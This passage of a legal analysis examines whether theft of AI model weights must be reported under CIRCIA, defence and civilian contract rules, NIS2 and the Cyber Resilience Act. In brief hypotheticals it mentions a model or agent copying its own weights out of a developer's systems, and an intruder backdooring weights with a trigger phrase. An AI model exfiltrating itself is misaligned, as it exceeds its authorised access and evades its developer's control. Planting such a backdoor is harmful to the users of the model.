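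In April 2024, CISA published its proposed answers in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). The statute then gave it 18 months to finish the rule. Two months before that deadline, Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported a new target of May 2026, which CISA also missed. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security contributed to the delays.

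CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and does not appear to have been published since. These reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until 30 December. The text under review is not public, and the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (October 2026) that nobody outside government knows how far CISA has changed its proposal. The 2024 proposal is therefore the best available guide to how CIRCIA would treat stolen weights, but the final rule may change some of its details.

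For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A developer can report a theft voluntarily, using a form that CISA expanded on 9 November. The added questions include whether the incident involved malware, hacking or an insider. CISA can protect the developer's report from public disclosure.

### Whether an AI developer is a covered entity

A covered entity must belong to one of the 16 sectors, which include energy, dams, financial services and information technology. AI development is not a sector of its own. CISA defines the sectors using plans that government and industry bodies wrote together in the mid-2010s, which are broad enough to include restaurants, cemeteries and shopping centres. CISA believes the overwhelming majority of organisations belong to at least one sector. It gives law firms, advertising firms, political parties, graphic design firms, think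 tanks and public interest groups as examples of those that generally don't.

A developer that sells access to its models is almost certainly in the information technology sector, since it supplies software that customers use over the internet. The case is weaker for a laboratory that only does research. It could argue that it is more like a think tank than a software company, although running thousands of specialised chips would weaken that argument.

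Besides belonging to a sector, an organisation must either exceed the small-business size limit for its industry or meet one of a list of sector criteria. The Small Business Administration sets the size limits, using either revenue or number of employees. The revenue limits are at most tens of millions of dollars, so the leading developers would easily exceed them. A well-funded laboratory with few staff and little revenue might not exceed its limit, even though California's law would treat it as a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model.

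A small developer could still qualify under the sector criteria, none of which mentions AI models or data centres. The most relevant criterion covers a company that "knowingly provides or supports" information technology for the federal government. Selling a chatbot to one federal department would be enough. A developer might not meet the "knowingly" requirement if an agency used its model through a cloud company's marketplace without the developer's knowledge.

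Another criterion covers software with powerful access to other systems, such as programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data. An AI agent might meet it if customers install the agent on their own machines and let it run commands and change files, though an ordinary website chatbot probably does not. As agents make up more of what developers sell, this criterion could apply to companies that have never dealt with the government.

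Owning data centres would strengthen the case that a developer belongs to the information technology sector, but would not alone satisfy a sector criterion. A developer that built its own power stations could qualify separately if it became subject to the electricity industry's incident reporting rules. SpaceX, which owns xAI, would qualify as a satellite operator and internet provider. However, CISA applies the tests to each legally distinct organisation, so an AI subsidiary might have to meet them itself.

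To explain how it chose the criteria in its proposal, CISA wrote that an organisation could be a covered entity because it holds "sensitive intellectual property" whose compromise could seriously harm national or economic security, even if the stolen information was unlikely to help anyone disrupt critical infrastructure. This description fits AI developers unusually well, but it illustrates CISA's reasoning and does not create another criterion. A developer that failed the size test and all the listed criteria would therefore not be covered just because its weights were valuable. The description does suggest, however, that CISA would not regard such a company as outside the law's purpose.

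Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) write in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that it remains unclear whether the rule will apply to non-US organisations, which would include foreign developers, or to infrastructure outside the country.

### Four tests for a serious incident

A covered entity would have to report a "substantial cyber incident", meaning one that leads to at least one of four results:

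- *Loss of security:* a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its computer systems.
- *Safety:* a serious effect on the safety and resiliency of its operations.
- *Disruption:* an interruption of its business or of its ability to deliver goods or services.
- *Third-party compromise:* unauthorised access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or service provider, or the supply chain.

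Weight theft best fits the loss-of-security test, because copying secret files destroys their confidentiality. CISA wrote that a large data breach "or otherwise meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically count. One of its examples of a reportable incident is the deliberate removal of sensitive data for an unauthorised purpose, such as by downloading it to a flash drive or an online storage account, which is how an employee might steal weights. In that example, the data need not be personal and the thief need not have used it. A developer would therefore have to report the theft of its best model even if it had injured nobody and was too small to matter to shareholders.

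Whether the loss is "substantial" depends on factors such as the type and volume of the data and how long the loss lasts. The theft of an unreleased frontier model's weights should qualify because of the type of data alone, but a retired model is a less clear case. CISA added that a theft too minor to report at first can become reportable if the thief leaks the data or credibly threatens to. If someone copied an old model and later threatened to publish it, the 72-hour reporting period could therefore start long after the theft. Weights the developer has already made public aren't confidential, so copying them would not count.

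An intruder could also cause a reportable incident without taking any weights. CISA would typically treat an outsider's persistent access to a system as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and would sometimes treat even brief access to the most powerful accounts the same way. This matters because a developer may be able to prove that someone broke in but not that they took any files. An attack blocked by the developer's defences would not count, because the statute covers only incidents that actually harm systems or information.

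The proposed definition applies regardless of an incident's cause, so it would probably cover a model that copied itself out without permission. It excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith while doing what the system's owner requested, so a developer would not have to report that a security firm it hired to test its defences had copied the weights.

This exception could produce odd results for accidents and AI agents. CISA's examples include a contractor who misconfigures a customer's device by mistake, so a contractor who accidentally made a folder of weights public might also fall within the exception. Item 1.05, by contrast, generally covers accidents. A stranger who then downloaded the files would not be acting in good faith, so the download could still be reportable. If an AI agent copied weights to an outside server while working on a task the developer had set, the developer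 might argue that the agent was following a request in good faith. But the exception covers acts by an "entity", a word CISA uses for people and organisations with legal standing.

The safety and disruption tests fit weight theft poorly because CISA would require an actual effect on the developer's own operations, and after a theft the developer still has its files and its service still runs. Harm that a thief might later do to a power grid would not count. But the developer's response could satisfy the disruption test. If a company shuts down part of its system to contain a malicious attack, CISA would count the shutdown as a result of the attack. A developer that took its main model offline for several days while it searched for an intruder would therefore have a reportable incident, even if it never found out whether the weights had been stolen.

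The third-party test is the easiest to meet when it applies, because it doesn't require the access to be substantial. CISA explained that an attack through a shared supplier can harm the country as a whole even if each victim suffers little. If a thief exploited a flaw in a cloud provider's service to reach the storage where a developer keeps its weights, the developer would have to report any unauthorised access to its systems or nonpublic information, even if the thief copied nothing. The same would be true if the thief got in through a tampered update to software the developer used.

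The supplier must be the weak point, however. If the thief logged into the cloud with a password stolen from the developer's own engineer, the provider's service worked as intended, and the developer would have to rely on the loss-of-security test. CISA gave the similar example of an unauthorised employee reaching a system through a gap in the company's own access controls. The developer would not need to be certain that the access came through a supplier, as a reasonable belief would be enough.

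If a customer's weights were stolen, the cloud provider would have to report only if it were a covered entity, which a large provider almost certainly is, and suffered a substantial incident of its own. This could happen indirectly if so many customers were affected that the provider's business suffered a major disruption.

CIRCIA is unlikely to cover distillation, because a customer who collects a model's answers receives only what the service is designed to provide, even if the customer's purpose violates the terms of use.

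### Deadlines and contents

The 72 hours include nights and weekends, and would run even if the developer had not yet identified the thief or estimated the cost. If the developer did not know the cause of an incident, the 72 hours would start once it reasonably believed that somebody had acted without lawful authority. For instance, security staff might find that several terabytes had left a storage server overnight. They could first check whether a colleague had made an authorised backup. Once they reasonably believed that nobody had approved the transfer, they would have 72 hours to report it, even if they had not traced where the files went.

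If a thief demanded money to keep the weights secret and the developer paid, the developer could also have to report the payment within 24 hours. The payment must result from a "ransomware attack", which CISA would define to include the use of malicious code to threaten the confidentiality of data. An attack in which a hacker used such code to copy the weights and then demanded money would probably qualify. Extortion by an employee who took a copy on a flash drive might not, because the definition requires malicious code or another digital mechanism. The developer would still have to report the theft itself. If it paid within the first 72 hours, it could report the theft and the payment together.

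The report would be much longer than the descriptions that the state AI laws require. It would cover the affected systems and their physical locations, the kinds of information taken, the flaws that the attacker exploited, the defences in place and anything that might identify the attacker. The developer would have to supply a copy of any malicious software it had. It need only provide what it knows at the time, but must add substantial new information promptly.

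This duty to update would last until the developer told CISA that the incident had ended and that it had "fully mitigated and resolved" it. The phrase suits a ransomware attack better than a theft of files, because a company can rebuild its systems but cannot recall stolen copies. The EU code of practice includes the qualifier "if possible", which CISA's proposed text lacks. On a strict reading, a developer could never close the case, and would have to tell CISA if it learned years later who was using the copy. That would be useful to the government, but CISA would need to say whether it intended the duty to last that long.

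*US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) describes the protections for companies that report and the penalties for those that don't. The public could not obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and regulators could not use them as evidence in enforcement actions. Companies would have to keep related records for two years. CISA could subpoena a company that failed to report and refer it to the Justice Department. It could also refer a federal contractor to the officials who can bar it from government work. That might worry a developer with large federal contracts more than the penalty under California's AI law.

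### Pressure to narrow the rule

Most companies that objected to the proposal thought it covered too much. Poireault quotes an estimate of about 316,000 covered entities. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024) gives CISA's forecasts of more than 200,000 reports and $2.6 billion in costs by 2033. CISA scheduled town halls on the rule for March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *DHS Announces Virtual Town Halls on CIRCIA Final Rule*, and held them in June.

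Fein and colleagues report that many participants wanted CISA to drop the size test. Several complained that the four impact tests would flood the agency with reports of little value. CISA did not promise to change any of these tests, but it repeatedly asked speakers for exact wording and objective criteria, which Fein and colleagues take as a sign that it was considering clarifications. Participants also worried that a collection of reports on companies' systems and unrepaired flaws would attract hackers, and CISA seemed more open to asking for less detail than to changing the tests. Frontier developers have good reason to share this concern, because a description of how they store their weights would help anyone trying to steal them.

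Dropping the size test would probably not exempt the leading developers from reporting. Most of them sell to the federal government or offer agents with extensive access to customers' computers, so they could still qualify under the information technology criteria. But a large developer that sold only ordinary chatbots to private customers would no longer have to report the theft of its weights to CISA, even though that theft could be just as dangerous.

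A narrower definition of an incident could exclude weight theft from the rule. Before CISA published its proposal, some commenters urged it to require reports only of incidents that affect critical systems. The federal definition of critical infrastructure covers systems and assets whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. Copying a model neither incapacitates nor destroys it, so a test based on this definition would not cover the theft even if officials regarded the model as a vital national asset. CISA rejected the idea in 2024, partly because companies would have to decide in advance which of their systems were critical.

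Objective criteria carry a similar risk. A threshold based on hours of lost service would exclude weight theft, since weights can be stolen without interrupting service. One based on the number of people whose records were exposed would also exclude most weight thefts, because a model is not a customer database. These thresholds would make the rule easier to apply to hospitals and banks, but they would not cover information that is valuable for what its holder can do with it.

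CISA could avoid this without requiring many more reports. The statute requires CISA to consider the sensitivity of the data as well as the number of people affected, so it could keep a separate category for especially sensitive information and name unreleased model weights as an example. Very few companies hold such weights, and they would presumably rarely lose them. No one seems to have proposed this at the town halls. Fein and colleagues expect the final requirements to stay close to the original ones. If so, the loss-of-security test would still cover most serious thefts.

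### Defence contracts

Many military suppliers must already report cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering them. A standard clause in their contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, imposes this duty and also requires them to protect certain sensitive but unclassified information. According to Poireault, the duty applies to 72,000 contractors and subcontractors. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the department can examine them.

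Not every developer that sells to the department has this duty, because the department generally leaves the clause out of contracts that are solely for off-the-shelf items. Where the clause is present, its main trigger is an incident that affects "covered defense information" or a computer system that handles it, and the contractor must report such an incident. Covered defense information is unclassified information that requires protection under federal rules and that the department supplies, or the contractor creates or uses, in carrying out the contract.

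Weights could themselves be covered defense information if the developer adapted a model for the department, for example by training it further on restricted technical data about a weapon. A general-purpose model built for all the developer's customers would usually fall outside the definition, because the developer did not make it for the contract. But its theft could still be reportable if the thief took it from a system that also handled covered defense information.

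Whether a theft must be reported to the Defense Department therefore depends on how the developer arranges its computers and which copy of the weights is stolen, even if the copies are identical. If the developer keeps its master copy on a training cluster with no military data, a theft from that cluster would probably not trigger the clause. A theft from the servers that answer military users' questions probably would, because those servers need a copy of the weights to run the model and also process any restricted documents the users upload.

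The clause also covers incidents with a potentially harmful effect, so a contractor can't wait for proof that the thief opened the department's data. In this respect it is stricter than CIRCIA, which requires an actual impact. It also applies to subcontractors whose work involves the protected information, so it could cover a developer whose model a larger company builds into a military product.

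Some military AI projects use other kinds of agreement. In June 2025, for example, the department awarded OpenAI up to $200 million under a prototype agreement. The ordinary procurement rules do not automatically apply to such agreements. The department's regulations call for reporting terms in them too, but the developer's exact duties depend on what it signed.

A company of any size that must report under the defence clause would also meet one of CIRCIA's sector criteria. A small AI developer could therefore become a covered entity by taking on one sensitive military subcontract. It would then have to report substantial incidents anywhere in the company, including on systems unrelated to its military work.

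### The pending rule for other agencies

A similar duty may soon apply to suppliers of civilian agencies. In June 2026, the government proposed common rules for "controlled unclassified information", meaning sensitive data that is not secret enough to classify. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) gives Social Security numbers and information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure as examples. Contractors would have to report unauthorised access to this information within 72 hours of discovering it. Procurement lawyers told Starks that the rules could arrive by the end of 2026 and would probably be final before President Trump leaves office.

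A January 2025 draft gave contractors only eight hours to report and covered suspected incidents as well. The government later chose 72 hours, partly to match CIRCIA, but the Aerospace Industries Association still called this difficult and costly and asked for 30 days. A 30-day deadline could leave an agency unaware for a month that someone had stolen a model trained on its restricted files.

The proposed trigger is access to the controlled information, so the theft of an ordinary commercial model's weights would not usually count. It might count if the developer had fine-tuned the model on an agency's controlled documents, because models can memorise passages from their training data and a thief with the weights could try to extract them. The developer would have to judge whether the model had retained enough for the theft to count as access to the documents. If the original files were on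 the same server, the developer would also need to find out whether the thief had reached them.

Developers may not know that they hold controlled information. An industry source told Starks that agencies do not always mark it clearly. This is especially difficult for a company whose model processes many documents uploaded by government employees, because its staff might never read them. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with each agency which systems may receive controlled information and keeping its master weights on other systems.

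The proposal would also require contractors to meet security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A contractor that falsely claimed to meet them could face penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. An investigation into a theft could reveal such a false claim, so a developer with poor security might have more to fear from the investigation than from the penalty for reporting late.

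Contractors would apparently send these reports to a contact at each agency. The US Chamber of Commerce objected and wanted a single central office to receive them. A developer that lost a server holding controlled documents from three civilian agencies might have to notify all three. It might also have to notify the Defense Department if the server held military data, and CISA once CIRCIA takes effect. CIRCIA has an exception for companies that make a substantially similar report to another federal agency, but only if CISA has an agreement with that agency.

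## EU cybersecurity law: NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Besides the AI Act, the EU has two broad cybersecurity laws that can make weight theft reportable. NIS2 (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022) applies to organisations that provide important services, such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers. The Cyber Resilience Act, or CRA (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024), applies to companies that make hardware and software products. A thief is most likely to take weights from a developer's servers, so NIS2 is more likely to apply than the CRA.

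### When a developer is on the NIS2 list

NIS2 binds only the types of organisation listed in its two annexes. AI developers are not among them, so a developer has to report only if it also counts as one of the listed types. NIS2 also applies only to organisations that provide services or carry out activities in the EU and, with some exceptions, are at least medium-sized. That generally means having 50 or more staff, or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets, so every leading developer is big enough.

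The most likely category is cloud computing. NIS2 defines a cloud service as one that gives customers on-demand, remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, count software and applications among these resources. Many developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's programs send requests to the model. API access fits the definition well because customers can increase their use without asking anyone at the company, and the developer processes each customer's requests separately on shared machines.

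A consumer chatbot fits the definition of a cloud service less well. The recitals illustrate "on-demand administration" with customers who allot themselves server time or storage, whereas chatbot users type questions and don't manage any computing resources. If a user account were enough, almost any interactive website would be a cloud service. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell API access as well as chatbots, so a leading developer would rarely fall outside NIS2 for this reason.

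Several other categories could apply:

- *Data centres.* The list includes companies that house other organisations' computers, but not in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer that builds a data centre to train its models would become a provider only if it rented some of the capacity to others.
- *Search engines.* EU law defines an online search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites on any subject and return results in any format. Google and Microsoft run conventional search engines. A chatbot that searches the web before answering could also qualify, though one that answers only from its training could not.
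- *Social networks.* This category covers Meta's platforms and X, which xAI bought in 2025.
- *Managed services.* These companies operate or maintain customers' computer systems. A developer might qualify if it sold the administration of a customer's network as a service carried out by its AI agents, rather than just supplying the agents.
- *Research organisations.* Their main goal is applied research for commercial use. A laboratory that trains models but has not started selling them could be one.

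NIS2 applies to individual legal entities rather than to whole corporate groups. If one subsidiary runs a social network and another trains models, NIS2 does not automatically cover the second because it covers the first.

Sometimes only the cloud host has to consider reporting. If a US start-up trains a frontier model on rented machines and has no customers or offices in Europe, NIS2 does not bind it. But a large host almost certainly offers cloud services in the EU, so it would have to assess whether it must report the theft. It could argue that a break-in at an American data centre did not concern the services it provides in Europe.

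### Which country receives the report

Under NIS2, most organisations report in the country where they are established. A cloud, data centre, search, social network or managed service provider reports only in the country of its "main establishment", which is where it takes most of its decisions about managing cybersecurity risks. If it takes those decisions outside the EU, the main establishment is where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the most employees in the EU.

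The location of the servers does not determine which country a developer reports to. A Californian developer that runs all its security from San Francisco and has its largest EU office in Dublin would probably report to Ireland, even if the thief copied the weights from a machine in Finland.

A provider in one of these categories that offers services in the EU but is not established there must appoint a representative in an EU country where it offers them. The representative's duties include acting for the provider on incident reporting. Having a website that Europeans can open does not by itself count as offering services in the EU, but mentioning European customers might. If the provider appoints no representative, any EU country where it provides services may take legal action against it. These rules do not cover research organisations, so NIS2 generally could not bind a foreign laboratory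 that only does research unless it had an establishment in the EU.

NIS2 is a directive, so it imposes duties on companies only through the national laws that EU countries pass to implement it. Countries had until 17 October 2024 to pass these laws, and most missed the deadline. In May 2025, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 countries, including Ireland, that they had not fully done so. A country that has not passed its law can't enforce the directive's reporting duty against a private company. National laws can also be stricter than the directive. A developer's reporting duty therefore depends on the law of the country where it has its main establishment, and on whether that law is in force on the day of the theft.

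### The deadlines in Article 23

Article 23 of NIS2 requires covered organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware. They must send a final report within a month of the notification. All three go to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a public body that helps organisations deal with attacks, or in some cases to the regulator.

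The early warning can be very short, since it mainly serves to alert the CSIRT. It must indicate, where applicable, whether the developer suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident might affect other countries. The notification adds a first assessment of the severity and impact, and any available technical traces of the attacker. The final report describes the incident in detail, including its likely cause and what the developer has done about it.

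If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the developer sends a progress report then and the final report within a month after it finishes handling the incident. This suits weight theft better than CISA's proposed duty to keep sending updates, which might never end.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) explains when the reporting deadlines start to run for digital providers. They start when the provider becomes aware of a significant incident, which means it has assessed a suspicious event and has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that such an incident has occurred. It must make this assessment promptly, including when the tip is from a customer or a journalist. If a developer reached that degree of certainty at 10:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, it would have to send the early warning by 10:00 on Tuesday and the notification by 10:00 on Thursday.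 By comparison, the EU's code of practice for AI models gives signatories five days to report a theft.

The CSIRT or regulator should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and must offer advice if the developer asks for it. Reporting does not in itself increase the developer's liability. However, the authorities can tell the public about the incident, or order the developer to do so, if they think disclosure is in the public interest. They must consult the developer first but don't need its agreement. "Essential" entities, a category that includes large cloud providers, can be fined for serious failures to comply, including failures to report. Countries must set the maximum fine for these entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

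### What makes a theft significant for a digital provider

The reporting duty covers only significant incidents. For cloud, data centre, search, social network and managed service providers, among others, the Commission's regulation lists the criteria for a significant incident. An incident has to meet only one of them, and several could apply to the theft of model weights.

The financial criterion covers incidents that have caused, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. The threshold is therefore €500,000 for any company with turnover above €10 million. A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity* notes that the Commission raised the threshold from €100,000 in its draft and limited the criterion to direct losses.

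The European Commission counts overtime, lawyers, forensic investigators, compensation to customers and forgone revenue as direct losses, but not fines or later security improvements. Investigating the theft of a frontier model could easily cost more than €500,000. The developer might therefore have to report the theft even if it lost no customers and the amount was far too small to matter to shareholders under US securities law.

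A separate criterion covers an incident that "has caused or is capable of causing the exfiltration of trade secrets" belonging to the provider. It requires no minimum loss or interruption of service. It also doesn't require an outside attacker, so it could cover theft by an employee who was allowed to open the files but not to take them, or a model copying its own weights out of the provider's systems.

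The words "capable of" matter when the evidence is incomplete. If an intruder reached the storage where a developer keeps its weights, the developer would probably have to report the intrusion even if it could not tell from its logs whether any files had been taken. The words are probably best read as requiring that the intruder had a realistic way to reach and copy the secrets. A literal reading could cover nearly every break-in at a company with valuable secrets, and under NIS2 an attack that the developer's defences stopped is only a "near miss", which does not have to be reported.

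To meet the criterion for malicious access, the access must be successful, unauthorised, suspected to be malicious and capable of causing severe operational disruption. An intruder who could only read files would not meet this test, but one who gained control of the servers that run the model would. That intruder could shut down the servers or corrupt the weights, and the test is met even if they do neither. The Commission's example is an attacker who gets into a system in advance to disrupt it later.

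For cloud providers, an incident is also significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of data "related to the provision of a cloud computing service". Close equivalents apply to the other types of digital provider. The weights of a model that customers are using should count as such data, because the service consists largely of running them. The weights of an unreleased model have no such connection with the service, so their theft would have to meet the criteria for trade secrets or financial loss instead.

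This further criterion is also the most important one for a developer's cloud host. A customer's weights are not normally the host's own trade secrets, but storing the customer's files is part of its service. On a literal reading, the host would have to report a malicious theft of those files even if the thief used a password stolen from the customer. CISA's proposed third-party test would not cover that situation. The host might not know about the theft until the developer told it, which could start the host's own assessment.

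The regulation also covers incidents capable of causing a death or considerable damage to someone's health. The theft of a model able to help build a biological weapon arguably meets this test as soon as it happens, whereas California's law requires an actual death or injury. However, the Commission had more direct effects in mind, such as an attack that makes emergency services unavailable. A provider would seldom need to settle this point, because the theft of such a model would almost certainly meet another criterion.

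A developer would have a weak argument that a theft falls outside Article 23 because its service continues. The article refers to incidents with a significant impact on "the provision of their services", but it defines significant incidents to include those that cause only financial loss. The trade-secret criterion would also have very little use if it required a disruption as well.

### Whether weights are trade secrets

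The regulation takes its definition of a trade secret from Directive (EU) 2016/943, which sets three conditions:

- *The information is secret.* People who normally deal with such information must not generally know it or be able to obtain it easily. Competitors may know roughly how a developer built its model, but the directive also protects the "precise configuration" of a secret's components, and the exact values of a closed model's weights are not public. Sharing them with a cloud host under a confidentiality agreement would not change this. Weights that anyone can download fail the condition.
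- *It has commercial value because it is secret.* A developer can charge for its best model largely because nobody else can run it. Potential value counts too, so a model that the developer has not yet released can qualify. A retired model is a weaker case, though it may still reveal useful things about its successors.
- *Its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.* These might include encryption, limits on which employees can reach the files and confidentiality clauses in contracts. The steps need not be perfect, and the success of a theft does not prove that they were unreasonable.

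The weights of a closed frontier model should meet all three conditions, although the EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the question. The directive covers technological information and does not require that a person be able to read it, which weighs against the argument that billions of numbers no human can interpret are not "information". For a leading developer that sells cloud services in the EU, NIS2 therefore makes the theft of closed weights reportable even if there is no injury, no outage and no proof that the thief has used them.

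The condition about reasonable steps could benefit careless developers. A developer that protected its weights poorly could argue that they were never a trade secret, so no trade secret was stolen. But by arguing this, it would weaken any trade-secret lawsuit against the thief and come close to admitting that it had broken NIS2's separate duty to secure its systems. The cost of the investigation might also make the theft reportable anyway.

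A corporate group's structure could cause more difficulty, because the secret must belong to the entity that has the duty to report. If a US parent company owns the weights and an Irish subsidiary provides the cloud service, the subsidiary could claim that the stolen secret was not its own. That argument would be less convincing if the subsidiary controlled a copy, since the Trade Secrets Directive treats anyone who lawfully controls a trade secret as its holder.

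### Organisations outside the Commission's thresholds

The Commission's regulation does not cover research organisations, so a research laboratory on the NIS2 list must apply the general test in Article 23 instead of these criteria. Under that test, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people or companies. The loss of a trade secret therefore counts only if it has caused, or could cause, one of these harms.

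A laboratory with no customers has little service to disrupt, so whether it must report a theft would depend on the loss to itself or the damage to others. It might expect the theft to reduce its future sales or put off investors, but NIS2 sets no threshold figure for the loss and does not make clear whether the loss must be severe, as the disruption must be. The laboratory could also consider how the thief might use the model to harm others, though it would have very little evidence for predicting this. A theft of the same files could therefore be clearly reportable for a cloud provider but open to argument for a laboratory.

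The general test also applies to many customers, such as hospitals and carmakers, that keep a private copy of a developer's model on their own machines. They would have even less reason to report a theft, because most of the commercial loss would fall on the developer. The main question would then be whether that loss counts as "considerable damage" to another company. Banks would instead follow the EU's separate rules on digital resilience in finance.

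### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Most of its other provisions, including those on fines, apply from 11 December 2027. The CRA binds manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them.

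Software that runs only on the developer's servers is usually outside the CRA. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026. Under this guidance, software counts as a product only if users receive it in a form they can run on their own systems, for example by downloading and installing it. Browser-based chatbots and APIs are therefore generally not products. Phone apps count as products, as do coding agents that run on a programmer's computer.

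However, the servers behind an app can be part of the product. They count as "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed the processing, or was responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A chatbot app can't answer questions without its model, so the servers that run a developer's model for its own app probably qualify. Internal systems don't. Orrick's examples include the tools a manufacturer uses to build its software and distribute security updates. Clusters that train models and stores of unreleased weights seem to be internal systems too.

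A manufacturer must report two kinds of event:

- *An actively exploited vulnerability.* There must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in the product, in some system, without the permission of that system's owner.
- *A severe incident affecting the product's security.* According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems.

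Theft of model weights from a server will usually be neither an actively exploited vulnerability nor a severe incident under the CRA. Suppose a thief logs into a training cluster with a stolen password and copies an unreleased model. The thief has not exploited a flaw in anything the developer sells, and customers' apps protect their data as well as before. The theft may do the developer serious harm, but reporting under the CRA depends on the security of products.

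### Facts that would bring a theft under the CRA

The simplest case is a theft that exploits a flaw in the developer's own downloadable software. Engineers at AI developers use their companies' coding agents at work. If a hacker exploited a flaw in such an agent to take over an engineer's laptop, then used the engineer's access to copy the weights, the developer would have to report the flaw, even if it were the only known victim. The report would concern the flaw rather than the weights, because hackers could attack other users of the agent in the same way.

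If the thief exploited another company's product, that company would have to report the attack once it became aware of it. A developer that told a supplier how the thief got in could therefore trigger the supplier's duty to report, even though the supplier had lost nothing.

Some customers want to run a closed model on their own hardware, so a developer may supply the weights inside a protected software product. A thief who broke that protection at a customer's site would have exploited a flaw in the product and defeated its ability to protect important data, so both triggers could apply. But if the customer extracted the weights from its own machine, the first trigger probably would not apply, because it requires someone to exploit the flaw without the system owner's permission. The same is true of someone who extracts a small model from their own phone.

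Theft from the servers that run a model for the developer's app is harder to classify. If those servers are part of the product, the weights on them could be "important data" that the product failed to protect. The developer could argue that the CRA is meant to protect users, not the manufacturer's intellectual property. That argument would fail if the intruder could also read users' conversations, which broad access to those servers might allow.

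The case for reporting would be much stronger if the intruder also altered the model's weights. The intruder could train the model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input. If the model controls an agent on customers' computers, it could then run malicious code there, which would meet the definition of a severe incident. Even an alteration made on a training cluster could reach customers through the next version of the model.

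Copying the weights might itself increase the danger to users if the thief used them to find prompts that take control of the official agent. Under the CRA's recitals, an attack on a manufacturer's development process can be severe if it could increase the cybersecurity risk to users. Their example is an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel for security updates, which threatens users much more directly than studying stolen weights does. A developer could reasonably argue that it need not report the theft until it has some evidence that the theft exposed a weakness in its product.

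### ENISA's reporting platform

The CRA's first two deadlines match those of NIS2. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting obligations, a manufacturer has 24 hours from becoming aware to send an early warning and 72 hours from the same point to send a full notification. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the notification. For an exploited vulnerability, it is due 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. According to Orrick, the Commission wants "becoming aware" to have the same meaning as under NIS2 and data protection law.

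Manufacturers file reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It opened on the day the reporting duties began. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, explains that one submission goes to both ENISA and the CSIRT that the manufacturer selects. That CSIRT then passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. It can delay this in exceptional circumstances, for instance if sharing the report more widely would create a security risk. In that case, ENISA may receive only part of the report at first.

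The manufacturer has to report to the right CSIRT, or it may have to submit the report again. The right one is usually in the EU country where it takes most decisions about the security of its *products*. That country may differ from the one that counts under NIS2, which is where the manufacturer manages cybersecurity risks to the organisation. A manufacturer without a main establishment in the EU goes first by the country where its authorised representative acts for the most products, then by its importers, its distributors and finally its users.

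The platform is available only in English and can't yet receive reports automatically from a company's own software. Its counter for the 72-hour notification runs out 48 hours after the manufacturer submits its early warning, so a manufacturer that sends the warning promptly may see its notification marked as overdue before the legal deadline. Addleshaw Goddard recommend considering a voluntary report if it is unclear how to classify an event, but the platform does not accept voluntary reports yet. A developer unsure whether a theft falls under the CRA could instead report it voluntarily to a CSIRT under NIS2, which allows this even for organisations that are not on its list.

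ENISA's platform accepts only CRA reports. If a thief stole a developer's model weights by exploiting a flaw in its coding agent, the developer might have to report the flaw on that platform and the theft through its national NIS2 channel. Both early warnings would be due within about a day. The Commission has proposed a common portal for both kinds of report.

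## Data breach law: whether stolen weights contain personal data

Data protection law is meant to protect the people whom information describes, not the company that loses it. The EU's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It binds organisations established in the EU and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there, so it applies to every leading AI developer. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't have to be secret or sensitive, so a name and work phone number on a public website count.

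### What the GDPR requires after a breach

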